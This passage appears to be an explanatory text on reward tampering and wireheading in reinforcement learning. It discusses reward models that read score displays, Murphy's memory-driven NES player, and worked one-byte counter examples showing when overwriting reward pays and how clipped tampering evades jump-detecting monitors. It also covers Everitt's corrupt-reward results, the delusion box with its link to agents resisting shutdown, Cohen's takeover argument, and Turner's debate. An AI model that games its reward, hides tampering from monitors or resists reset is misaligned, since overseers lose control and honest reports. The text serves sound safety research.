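Without the display, the return of the Seaquest agent that depended on the reward model fell by 24%, the smallest drop of the four, although one might expect that agent to suffer most. The corresponding Breakout agent lost 37%, even though its reward model worked as before.

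Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, by 28% in Breakout and 47% in Seaquest. Removing the display doesn't change the true reward, so a faulty reward model can't explain these drops. The agents may have used the visible score, or the runs may have differed by chance. The table has one figure per condition and no measure of spread, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

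Michaud and colleagues conclude that a reward model's output can change a great deal without ruining the agent's behaviour. They found a clearer case in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. The agent covers the goal when it stands on it, and the reward model had learned to output roughly 1 whenever no goal was visible. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the model's output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. Agents trained on this model still walked to the goal. But if the world had contained an object that removed all the goals, the model would have rewarded the agent for going to that object instead.

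The Seaquest model has a similar weakness, which makes it a warning even though no agent tampered with anything. When ALE computes the reward from memory, the score on the screen is only a copy, and changing it does not affect the reward. When a model computes the reward from the screen instead, changing those pixels alone can produce reward, so the display becomes an unintended reward counter. A Seaquest agent cannot draw on its own screen, but the cleaning robot might be able to disturb a display. If its reward model had learned from camera footage with a score display on the wall, the robot might earn reward by knocking the display until it flickered.

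A visible score also makes reward models look better than they are. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing it from tests of reward learning, because a model can pass by reading the score without learning anything about the game. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had already blacked it out for a similar reason.

### A player whose objective is memory

The systems described so far read memory or a display to help them earn or predict a reward that the game defines. Murphy (2013) instead made the memory values themselves the objective. The paper, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, is jokey, but the program it describes works. The program plays Nintendo Entertainment System games using only the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, without the picture or sound.

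A person first records a short stretch of play, about 4,000 frames or just over a minute in Super Mario Bros. Without being told where the score is, the program then looks for bytes that went up during the recording, on the assumption that winning means making numbers go up.

One byte is often not enough. After World 1-4 in Super Mario Bros. comes World 2-1, so the level number falls just when the player has made progress. The program therefore compares several bytes in a fixed order, much as one compares two numbers by their leading digits. For a list $L$ of memory locations $L_1, \dots, L_k$, memory $M'$ ranks above memory $M$ if it has the larger value at the first location where they differ:

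$$M <_L M' \iff M[L_p] < M'[L_p], \quad p = \min\{i : M[L_i] \neq M'[L_i]\}$$

The program builds many such lists from different parts of the recording. It gives the most weight to those that rank the end of the recording far above the beginning.

To play, the program uses the emulator's ability to save and restore the game. In each round it tries about 40 different inputs, each ten frames long, and follows each one with about 40 longer continuations. It keeps the input whose continuations raise the chosen memory values most. This makes it a planner with a perfect model of the game, but it is slow, taking about an hour to compute 16 seconds of play.

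The program sometimes played impressively. It completed World 1-1 every time, and its latest version completed World 1-2 in all of about three attempts. It exploited a bug that counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even when the enemy is above him. In Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, it cleared more levels than Murphy had in his recording.

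Murphy's program failed where the numbers it tracked could rise without bringing it closer to winning. The memory values that go up include a frame counter and the current position in the background music, both of which advance even if the player does nothing. During development, the program's planned continuations sometimes all turned into "press no buttons", and Murphy had to add limits to prevent this. In World 1-2, Mario jumped onto a ledge to collect four coins and then stayed there until time ran out. Getting off the ledge required turning back, and the counters kept rising while he stayed. Correcting an error in the weights fixed this, but Mario then jumped into a pit at the start of World 1-3. Murphy believes this was the best option by the program's measure, because the objective didn't include lives and restarting lost little progress.

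In The Karate Kid, the player has to reduce the opponent's health, but the program could only track values that go up. In Tetris, each placed piece earns a few points immediately, which is probably why the program stacked pieces as fast as it could. It never completed a line, and it paused the game just before it would have lost.

If finishing the game is the true goal, these failures are reward gaming, because the game wrote every value normally and the program tried to increase the wrong ones. The waiting Mario is a real example of an agent collecting reward from a clock, a mistake that a wrong address in a Gym Retro file could also cause.

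Tampering would have been possible in principle. In a footnote, Murphy describes the "Minus World", a glitch that leaves the number 36 in the byte that stores Mario's current world. The game has no World 36 and uses unrelated data as its map. Any ordering that compares the world number first would rank this state above everything in the human recording. Murphy doesn't report that the program ever found the glitch. If its search had come across the right inputs, such an ordering would have favoured them, because it compares only the values of the bytes, regardless of how they were produced.

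## Why a reward maximiser would overwrite the counter

If an agent can write to its counter and always chooses the plan with the highest return, it will overwrite the counter when that brings more reward than the task does. Whether overwriting brings more reward, and how the agent would do it, depends on the rule that turns the counter into reward.

### A one-byte counter

The counter is one byte that starts at 0 and stops at 255. An episode lasts 100 steps. Honest work adds 1 to the counter every 5 steps. The agent can instead walk to a terminal, which takes 3 steps and adds nothing to the counter, and from then on write any value into the counter at every step. The designer wants the work done, so the true reward is 20 for an agent that works throughout and 0 for one that goes straight to the terminal. The figures below are calculated from these rules, not taken from an experiment.

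Suppose the reward after each step is the counter's current value. An honest agent gets nothing for 4 steps, 1 for each of the next 5 steps, 2 for each of the 5 after that, and so on up to a single reward of 20 at step 100:

$$5\,(1 + 2 + \dots + 19) + 20 = 970$$

An agent that walks to the terminal writes 255 to the counter at step 4 and then receives a reward of 255 at every step to the end. These 97 rewards total 24,735, about 25 times what it would get by doing the intended task.

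Most games in the Arcade Learning Environment instead pay the change in the score, so the values in between cancel. If $c_t$ is the counter after step $t$, the return is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} (c_t - c_{t-1}) = c_{100} - c_0$$

A reward maximiser would overwrite the counter because doing so gives a return of 255, compared with 20 for doing the task honestly. The counter starts at 0 and can't end above 255, so further writes can't increase the return.

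Without discounting, this rule also makes the agent indifferent about when it tampers. It could work honestly for 96 steps, walk to the terminal, and write 255 at step 100. Its return would still be 255, and it would have completed 19 units of real work. Good behaviour for most of an episode is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't tamper at the end. With discounting, the agent does better by overwriting the counter early.

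The cap of 255 holds only if the code gives the agent a negative reward every time the counter falls. If an operator notices the overwriting and resets the counter to 0, the code might take 0 as its new starting point without giving a negative reward. The agent could then write 255 again and receive another 255 in reward, so it would gain from each reset.

Suppose the environment clips the change to between −1 and 1. Writing 255 earns a reward of 1 and puts the counter at its ceiling, so even honest work can't raise it further. That agent earns 1 in total instead of 20. But an agent that goes to the terminal and adds 1 at every step earns 97.

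| Reward after each step | Honest work | Writing 255 once | Adding 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| the counter's value | 970 | 24,735 | 4,753 |
| the change in the counter | 20 | 255 | 97 |
| the change, clipped to between −1 and 1 | 20 | 1 | 97 |

Clipping also removes the cap, because a fall of 255 now gives a reward of −1 instead of −255. In a longer episode, the agent could raise the counter from 0 to 255 in 255 steps, drop it back to 0 in one step, and start again. Each cycle of 256 steps would give a total reward of 254.

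The reward rule therefore determines which kind of tampering earns the most reward, and so what tampering looks like. A monitor that looks for sudden jumps would catch the best strategy under either of the unclipped rules. Under the clipped rule, the best strategy makes the counter rise steadily by 1, much as it would for an unusually productive worker.

Moving the terminal further away does little to prevent tampering. If reward is the counter's value, four steps at 255 earn more than an episode of honest work, so the agent still gains by tampering after a walk of 96 steps. With clipping, tampering and honest work earn the same reward when the walk is 80 steps.

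Increasing the reward for honest work can help more. If honest work added 1 at every step, it would earn 100 under the clipped rule, and going to the terminal would reduce the agent's total by 3. Under the other two rules, the agent would still earn more by overwriting the counter. Clipping protects the counter in this example only when honest work earns close to the maximum reward.

### Why observed reward cannot reveal its own corruption

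The agent in the one-byte world simply wants reward. We might try to build an agent that instead wants the true reward and treats the counter only as evidence about it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well such an agent could do.

Their model, the *corrupt reward MDP*, is a close relative of the corrupt feedback MDP, but its corruption function $C_s$ depends only on the current state $s$ and the true reward there. With $\dot{R}$ for true and $\hat{R}$ for observed reward,

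$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or causes a buffer overflow, and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, the corruption function $C_s$ turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. Elsewhere it may leave the reward unchanged. The model does not distinguish tampering from gaming, and the paper's examples also include the CoastRunners boat that circles for points.

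Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. If $\dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi)$ is the expected true reward that policy $\pi$ collects in environment $\mu$ up to time $t$, then

$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi') - \dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi)$$

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so the relevant measure is its *worst-case regret*, the largest regret it could have in any possible environment. The paper's main negative result is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy, including any learning algorithm, is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

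The proof pairs any environment whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption function is changed to cancel the swap. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects true reward $G$ over $t$ steps in the original, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror image.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true returns any policy can get in the original environment. The agent's regret there is $M - G$. In the mirror image, the best possible return is $t - m$, so the agent's regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M - m)/2$. Choosing the original environment with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the theorem.

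This means the robot is no safer avoiding the shower than staying in it. If it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, because a model that allows every kind of corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward.

They therefore made the problem easier by assuming that the designer has made some states safe, that only a limited number of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They then compared two idealised agents, one that maximises observed reward and one that accounts for the possibility that rewards are corrupt and maximises the true reward it expects given its observations.

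Both can still do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are ten risky states that the agent can move between freely, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Two of them are corrupt, with their rewards swapped, so the state that appears to give 1 really gives 0.1 and the state that appears to give 0.1 really gives 1. An agent that maximises observed reward explores all ten states and then stays in the worst one forever, losing 0.9 per step. In general, the loss per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

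The agent that tries to maximise true reward cannot find out which two states are corrupt. After exploring, it chooses the state whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward. Whichever state it chooses is corrupt and has the minimum true reward in at least one possible environment. So trying to maximise true reward doesn't help an agent whose only evidence is the observed reward.

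According to Everitt and colleagues, the problem arises because an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reward observed there is too high, no other state provides evidence to correct it. In the one-byte world, the agent's only evidence about the value of being at the terminal comes from the counter, which the agent itself sets while it is there.

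These worst-case results rule out a general method for recovering the true reward from observed reward alone, but they don't predict how often a particular agent will go wrong. They also no longer apply once the agent has another source of information. If it can learn about the terminal's reward while it is somewhere else, for example from a person's judgement, it can compare reports. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can learn the true reward as long as few enough states are corrupt.

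### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

The August 2019 version of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt and colleagues, uses *causal influence diagrams* to analyse what an agent has a reason to change. These diagrams extend a kind of decision diagram from the 1980s. This line of work is separate from the impossibility result, which concerns what an agent can know.

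A causal influence diagram consists of nodes and arrows. A square node is a decision by the agent, a round node is some other fact about the world, and a diamond is something the agent is trying to maximise. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop, so a quantity that changes over time, such as the counter, needs a separate node for each step.

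In a causal diagram, an agent can affect only the nodes downstream of its actions, and it has a reason to affect one only if reward lies further downstream. It has an incentive to control such a node if at least one path from the node to reward bypasses the agent's later actions. Otherwise, the node is useful to the agent only as a source of information.

The one-byte world has two paths from action to reward. One runs from the action to the work done, then to the counter, then to the reward. The other skips the work and runs from the action straight to the counter, then to the reward. Removing write access deletes the direct arrow from action to counter and leaves the path through the work. Giving the agent read access adds a dotted arrow from the counter to its next action, but no new way for an action to change the counter.

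In the 2019 version, a *tampering incentive* is any incentive to control a node within the agent's reach. Taken literally, this includes the agent's incentive to do its work, since the work also lies between the action and the reward. The diagram therefore can't identify tampering unless someone marks which nodes belong to the reward process, as they would also have to do in an MDP.

### Rocks and diamonds

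Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. At each step the reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The registers $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ start at 1 and −1, respectively. The grid has a special square for each register. When the agent stands on one of these squares, the corresponding register switches between −1 and 1.

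A goal area with one diamond and one rock is worth 0 under the original settings, but 2 once the agent has stepped on the rock square. The agent therefore gets the most reward by switching the rock number to 1 and filling the goal area with everything available. Because the environment gives reward for the contents of the goal area at every step, a single visit to the rock square continues to yield reward until the episode ends, as overwriting the byte did when the byte's value was the reward.

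In the diagram, the problematic path runs from the agent's first action, through the later values of the two numbers, to the later rewards. A planner follows this path when it imagines each possible future and adds up the rewards that the numbers in that future would produce. A planner that judged every future by the present numbers would gain nothing from the rock square. The 2019 version concludes only that a standard agent "may" have an incentive to tamper. It gives an exception for a reward function that already assigns the maximum to every state. This fits the one-byte example, where the trip to the terminal was no longer worthwhile once the intended task earned almost the maximum.

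A simplified version with worked numbers shows that the difficulty of the task also matters. The agent relies on other people's feedback to learn what to collect. An expert has truthfully told it that the user wants diamonds, but it can also ask a fool, who always answers "rock". The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it collects the item named in the latest feedback. It can always collect a rock, but it finds a diamond only a quarter of the time. It has two actions.

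If the agent looks for diamonds twice, it expects to earn 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it asks the fool and then collects a rock, it earns 0 + 1 = 1. A standard reward maximiser therefore asks the fool, and the user gets no diamonds.

The result depends on how often the agent finds diamonds and how many actions it has left. If it found diamonds more than half the time, honest collecting would earn more than 1 and the fool would no longer be worth asking. With a single action left, asking the fool would earn nothing. With ten actions, honest collecting earns 2.5 and asking the fool earns 9. Tampering usually gives up reward at the start for a benefit later, so it becomes more attractive as the task gets harder and the episode gets longer.

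The diagrams describe the incentives of an agent that understands how its environment works. Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams because incentives indicate how agents will behave as they become more capable, but they say that an actual agent's behaviour also depends on its training algorithm, training data and chance. The rocks and diamonds example, like the one-byte example, shows which plan is best without showing whether a trained agent will find it.

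### The delusion box

An earlier, more abstract argument leaves out counters and terminals. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. At each step the agent writes a short program $d$ for the box. The world produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$ instead. At first, $d$ changes nothing.

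They compared four agents that value different things, all based on AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. No real computer can run it.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. Ring and Orseau calculate how confident it has to be that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to this, and $\bar{r}$ the reward per step it expects to earn without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Doing without it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, since even in a world with no box the agent can't earn more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box as soon as

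$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

For an agent that earns 1 every five steps by honest work, $\bar{r}$ is 0.2 and the threshold is about 56%. This is a cautious upper limit because it assumes that the agent gets nothing if it is wrong about the box, and that it would otherwise have earned the maximum. The actual threshold would often be much lower.

The *goal-seeking* agent aims to reach its goal as early as possible and uses its observations to judge whether it has succeeded. It programs the box to show it the shortest series of observations that would count as success, if that is quicker than achieving the goal. The *prediction-seeking* agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It makes the box produce an easily predictable sequence, so it no longer has to deal with the complicated world.

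Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent, whose goal is to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, avoids constant use of the box. It programs the box itself, so the box's output gives it no new information about the environment, and it keeps observing the environment instead. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. However, an agent that seeks only knowledge is of limited use for practical tasks such as cleaning an office.

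To benefit from the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, which blinds them. The reinforcement-learning agent changes only one number and can still see everything else. An agent with a reward counter has the same advantage, because overwriting the counter leaves the camera and every other sensor working. The agent loses any information the counter gave it about its progress, but it no longer needs that information.

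The agent does need to observe its environment if something could stop it. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's own program. In a simple case, the only possible change is to replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. They argue that the optimal reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can already give itself the maximum reward at every step, so it only has to make sure that it continues to exist. The hypothetical system administrator had a similar motive when it encrypted its computer after raising its reward variable.

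Whether an agent has a reason to protect a counter that reads 255 depends on the reward rule. If its reward is the counter's value, it benefits from keeping the counter at 255 for as long as it can. If its reward is the change in that value, it has already received all the reward it can get and gains nothing more from keeping the counter there.

Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" with arguments, not as theorems with proofs, and they assume the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists. A short reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, disputes how far the conclusion generalises. It argues that the natural way to avoid wireheading is to build agents that value states of the world, as represented in their own model, rather than their observations. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but the reply adds that agents with inaccurate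 models will run into simpler trouble first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Is the reward the task or the stored number?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn its goal from experience. They argue that it can never distinguish a message from what the message refers to. For example, a designer may send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that what was satisfactory was that the reward was sent, and no observation can refute this.

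In the one-byte world, the agent might consider two hypotheses. According to the task hypothesis, reward comes from completed work. According to the number hypothesis, it comes from changes in the byte. As long as the agent has only worked honestly, the byte has risen exactly when it completed some work, so both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. If $h$ is everything the agent has observed so far, then

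$$\frac{P(\text{number} \mid h)}{P(\text{task} \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{number})}{P(\text{task})}$$

However long the agent works, it learns nothing about whether the byte controls its reward. It can find out only by experiment, and the obvious experiment is to write to the byte and see whether a reward follows.

Suppose reward is the change in the byte and the agent tries this at the start of an episode. If the number hypothesis is right, it earns 255. If the task hypothesis is right, it has to walk back and has lost 7 steps, which leaves time for 18 units of work instead of 20. With probability $p$ for the number hypothesis, the experiment is worthwhile when

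$$255p + 18(1 - p) > 20$$

or when $p$ is above about 0.8%. An agent that thinks the task hypothesis a hundred times as likely should still go and look. When it does, it receives 255 and can discard the task hypothesis, because in this world the number hypothesis is correct. The designer may have meant the reward to stand for work, but the code pays for changes in the byte.

*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a follow-up essay by Cohen, says that the full argument rests on six assumptions. In paraphrase, they are:

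- A sufficiently advanced agent will come up with hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human would.
- It will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning and act rationally on that understanding.
- It probably has no strong built-in bias towards the task hypothesis and against the number hypothesis.
- An experiment to separate the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
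- If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions explain why the agent would go to the terminal, and the last two concern what happens if people try to stop it. An agent that cares about its stored number over a long period has a reason to remove even a small risk that someone will reset that number, and on these assumptions it would probably succeed. In an article about the paper for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues argue that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a capable enough agent of this kind. In his essay, Cohen assigns each assumption a probability and arrives at a chance of catastrophe above 35%, so even he doesn't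 treat the conclusion as certain.

Each assumption can be disputed. Against the one about bias, a designer might be able to build in a strong preference for the task hypothesis. In the one-byte example, this preference would have to exceed about 117 to 1, and the required strength grows with the possible gain from tampering. The designer also has some control over how much the agent loses by experimenting. If an operator ended the episode as soon as the agent touched the terminal, a mistaken experiment would lose the agent all 20 units of work. The agent would then need to give the alternative hypothesis a probability of about 8% before it tried.

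The assumption that the agent has a rich choice of actions fails for many existing systems. An Atari agent with 18 joystick positions may correctly conclude that its reward comes from a few bytes of memory and still have no way to write to them. The argument also assumes that the agent plans ahead. An agent that cared only about its next reward would never start the three-step walk to the terminal, because none of those steps gives any reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sighted agents, along with several other designs that might avoid the problem, and raise concerns about all of them.

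Critics have also objected that a trained agent may not aim at reward. Cohen discussed this question in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In an online discussion of his essay, he replied that the first assumption already covers it. He argued that the unknown environment includes whatever produces the reward, so an agent that forms good hypotheses about its environment will also form them about the source of its reward. He regretted that the wording didn't make this clear. His critics answered that an agent can know where its reward comes from without trying to get more of it.

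## Whether training leads an agent to the counter

The best policy in the one-byte world goes to the terminal, but a trained agent may not follow it. In an online essay, *Towards Deconfusing Wireheading and Reward Maximization*, Leo Gao argues that policies that set the reward's output register to a large number earn the most reward, whether or not a learning algorithm ever finds them. An algorithm that doesn't plan can find them only if the agent happens to try the right actions.

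### One choice between working and overwriting

*Policy-gradient* algorithms, one of the main families in reinforcement learning, adjust a policy using the agent's own experience. In the simple form that *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) describes, the algorithm lets the agent act, records each action and the return that followed, and computes its update from those recorded steps. For a single action $a$ with return $G$, the update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

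$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$, and the gradient is the direction that raises this probability fastest. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. A higher return produces a larger update towards the action that came before it.

The one-byte world becomes easier to follow if the agent makes only one choice per episode. Working returns 20 and overwriting returns 255, the totals when reward is the change in the counter. The policy has a single parameter and overwrites with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The update is then

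$$\Delta\theta = \begin{cases} +255\,\alpha\,(1-p) & \text{if the agent overwrites} \\ -20\,\alpha\,p & \text{if the agent works} \end{cases}$$

Let $p$ start at 1% and $\alpha$ be 0.01. One episode of overwriting raises $p$ to about 11%, and a second raises it to about 55%. If the agent works instead, $p$ falls very slightly, by an amount that doesn't depend on the number 255. About 40% of such agents would not overwrite in their first 100 episodes, and their $p$ would by then have fallen to about 0.83%.

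Averaged over both outcomes, the update is $235\,\alpha\,p(1-p)$. This is always positive, so training favours overwriting on average, and in that sense a policy-gradient algorithm does maximise reward. But when $p$ is small, the average update is roughly proportional to $p$. If the chance of overwriting is one in a trillion, the average update is almost zero, and a real run will almost certainly never include the rare overwriting episode that accounts for it.

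In this example, working makes overwriting less likely because the simple update raises the probability of any action with a positive return. Most practical algorithms first subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the return the agent usually gets. For an agent that has only ever worked, the baseline is 20, so further work doesn't change $p$. If the agent uses a neural network, training it on one situation can change the probability of an untried action in another, but the reward for the untried action doesn't affect that change.

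### How often chance finds an exploit

An Atari agent has no action for overwriting the score, so it would need to find a sequence of joystick inputs that triggers a fault. If an exploit takes ten exact inputs and each has 18 possibilities, the chance that ten random inputs are right is

$$\frac{1}{18^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{3.6 \text{ trillion}}$$

A standard training run lasts 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions at four frames per action. A random player would have about a 1 in 71,000 chance of hitting the sequence at some point in the run. The true chance is lower, because this calculation assumes that the exploit works from any position in the game, whereas Masterjun's run of Super Mario World needed about 100 seconds of preparation.

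The result depends heavily on the length of the sequence and the number of actions. The table gives the average number of times a particular sequence would occur in 50 million random decisions.

| Exact inputs needed | With 18 actions | With 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 476 | 195,000 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 12,200 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 763 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 48 |
| 14 | less than a billionth | 0.2 |

Breakout needs only four actions, so if it had a ten-input exploit that worked from any position, a random player would hit it dozens of times. The figure of 3.6 trillion therefore doesn't show that every Atari score is safe from an exploit found by chance.

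However, agents soon stop playing at random. If an agent with 18 actions chooses randomly once in 100 decisions, it takes any particular action other than its preferred one about once in 1,800 decisions. A particular sequence of three such actions would come up about once in 5.8 billion attempts. Sticky actions would also make a sequence of ten inputs, each different from the last, about 18 times rarer.

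The agent gets no reward for completing only part of the exploit. If each correct input earned a small reward, the agent could learn the sequence one input at a time, in about 18 tries per input, or 180 for all ten.

An agent can find the counter very easily if it has actions that write directly to memory. Suppose the designer adds commands that set any of the Atari's 128 bytes to any value, and the agent chooses at random among these and the 18 joystick actions. It will write to a given score byte about once in 128 decisions. The chance that it does so at least once is 54% in an episode of 100 decisions and about 90% over three episodes. If the designer instead adds a single button that raises the score, the agent will almost certainly press it in the first episode.

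### What shortens the search

Kumar and colleagues list several factors that make tampering more likely, and the first is the agent's capability. A more capable agent is better at finding ways to tamper and at recognising that they would increase its reward.

Planning is one such capability, because a planner can evaluate a sequence of actions without performing it. But it can only find exploits that its model of the world includes. A model learned from ordinary games of Breakout has no data on what happens when the stack overwrites a variable. Murphy's program used the emulator itself as a perfect model, so it would have predicted any glitch correctly. But it considered only about 1,600 futures in each round, a tiny number compared with 3.6 trillion.

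Prior knowledge raises the agent's initial chance of completing an exploit. If earlier training gave the agent a 50% chance of choosing each correct input, it would complete a ten-input exploit about once in 1,024 attempts. The knowledge might come from demonstrations, a similar terminal in an earlier task or, for a language model, text.

Another factor is how much a single action does. If one of 18 high-level commands starts the whole ten-input sequence, a random choice triggers it one time in 18. An agent could then tamper by issuing one command in an otherwise near-perfect plan for its task.

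Tampering also becomes more likely when the task and the feedback mechanism overlap. Kumar and colleagues compare policies that do the task well with policies that corrupt the feedback. If the two groups are clearly separate, training on the task may never lead to tampering, even though tampering is possible. If they overlap a lot, the agent may be unable to learn the task without accidentally corrupting its feedback. For example, an agent that moves boxes is less likely to influence a human supervisor than one whose task is to talk to that supervisor.

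The size and duration of the effect matter too. An agent could replace a system for collecting user ratings with one that always returns the maximum, or it could nudge the average by directing users' attention. Kumar and colleagues note that large, lasting changes may be easier for designers to block in advance. But any search for high reward favors these changes most. Duration also increases the size of a policy-gradient learner's update. If reward is the counter's value, a single write of 255 early in an episode is credited with a reward of 255 at every later step.

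Learning only from old recordings limits the opportunity to tamper, but Kumar and colleagues expect real systems to alternate between collecting data and learning from it, which would bring the opportunity back.

### Does a trained agent aim at reward?

The policy-gradient update makes an action more likely without giving the agent a goal. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner (2022) concludes from this that trained agents will not generally have reward as their main goal. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

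In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens whatever helps it recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot learns that pressing the button causes these updates. Turner argues that it would have no reason to press the button itself, because its past training never strengthened thoughts about getting updates. It would even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

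Turner answers two common arguments for the opposite view. The first is that mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement-learning algorithms reach the best possible policy. He replies that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

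Turner's conclusion is convincing for an Atari agent with a joystick, because an agent that has never triggered a score-changing fault has had no training that favours doing so. But the exploration arithmetic already supports this without any claim about what the agent values.

A direct write action is a much harder case for Turner's argument. He considers a robot that presses its reward button by accident early in training, and he doesn't dispute that training would then make it press the button again. He proposes keeping the button away from the robot until it can predict the effect of pressing it. A designer who includes a write action from the first episode does the opposite. Kumar and colleagues report that a standard agent in REALab consistently tampers.

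An agent that writes to its reward counter may be acting from habit rather than aiming at reward. The two kinds of agent would behave identically until the designer moved the counter to another address. The habitual agent would then keep writing to the old address, while the agent aiming at reward would look for the new one.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested a related argument in a list of ideas for others to develop. He wrote that a model would have to learn to value the transistors that store its reward in order to wirehead, and that this seemed extremely unlikely in any natural environment. His argument is plausible for the joystick agent, since nothing it does in training depends on the transistors as distinct from the game. But in a register world, the register is an object or address that the agent's actions affect directly. The agent with two actions also learned to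 overwrite its counter without valuing or representing transistors.

In the discussion of Gao's essay, one participant argued that if the simplest policy is one whose goal concerns memory registers, training will probably produce it. This is almost the reverse of Hubinger's point. Another doubted that arguments from simplicity can predict what neural networks will do.

Simplicity matters only when choosing between policies that earned equally high reward in training. For the joystick agent, raising the score bytes and playing for points normally require the same inputs, so a preference for the bytes would make no difference unless the agent later gained a way to write to them. If the agent can write to them directly during training, it soon finds through exploration that doing so earns more reward than playing. The simplicity argument therefore matters most for an agent that trains without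 a terminal and encounters one afterwards, because that agent faces the ambiguity between task and number that Cohen and colleagues describe. But nobody in the discussion of Gao's essay showed that the register policy is simpler for a neural network.

Turner later added a note limiting his essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which learn without a model of the environment. He also accepts that AIXI would wirehead. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of algorithms. Much of this disagreement depends on which algorithm is meant, because a planner can compare expected rewards each time it acts, while a model-free policy may use reward only during training.

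### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had argued that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, when its main goals form. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he notes that language models already know the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it. He now thinks direct reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He also says that recent reward hacking almost always involves unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, which he doesn't count as aiming at the reward signal.

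Readers of this follow-up disagreed about whether an AI would discover reward tampering through exploration. One expected an AI to become motivated to overwrite its reward only if it had seen an opportunity during training, and guessed that it would rarely find one by chance in a professional training system. Another found such exploration plausible and compared it to people trying drugs. Neither gave figures, but the number of discoveries depends on the chance per episode and the number of episodes. At one chance in ten million per episode, a run of 100 million episodes would include about ten discoveries.

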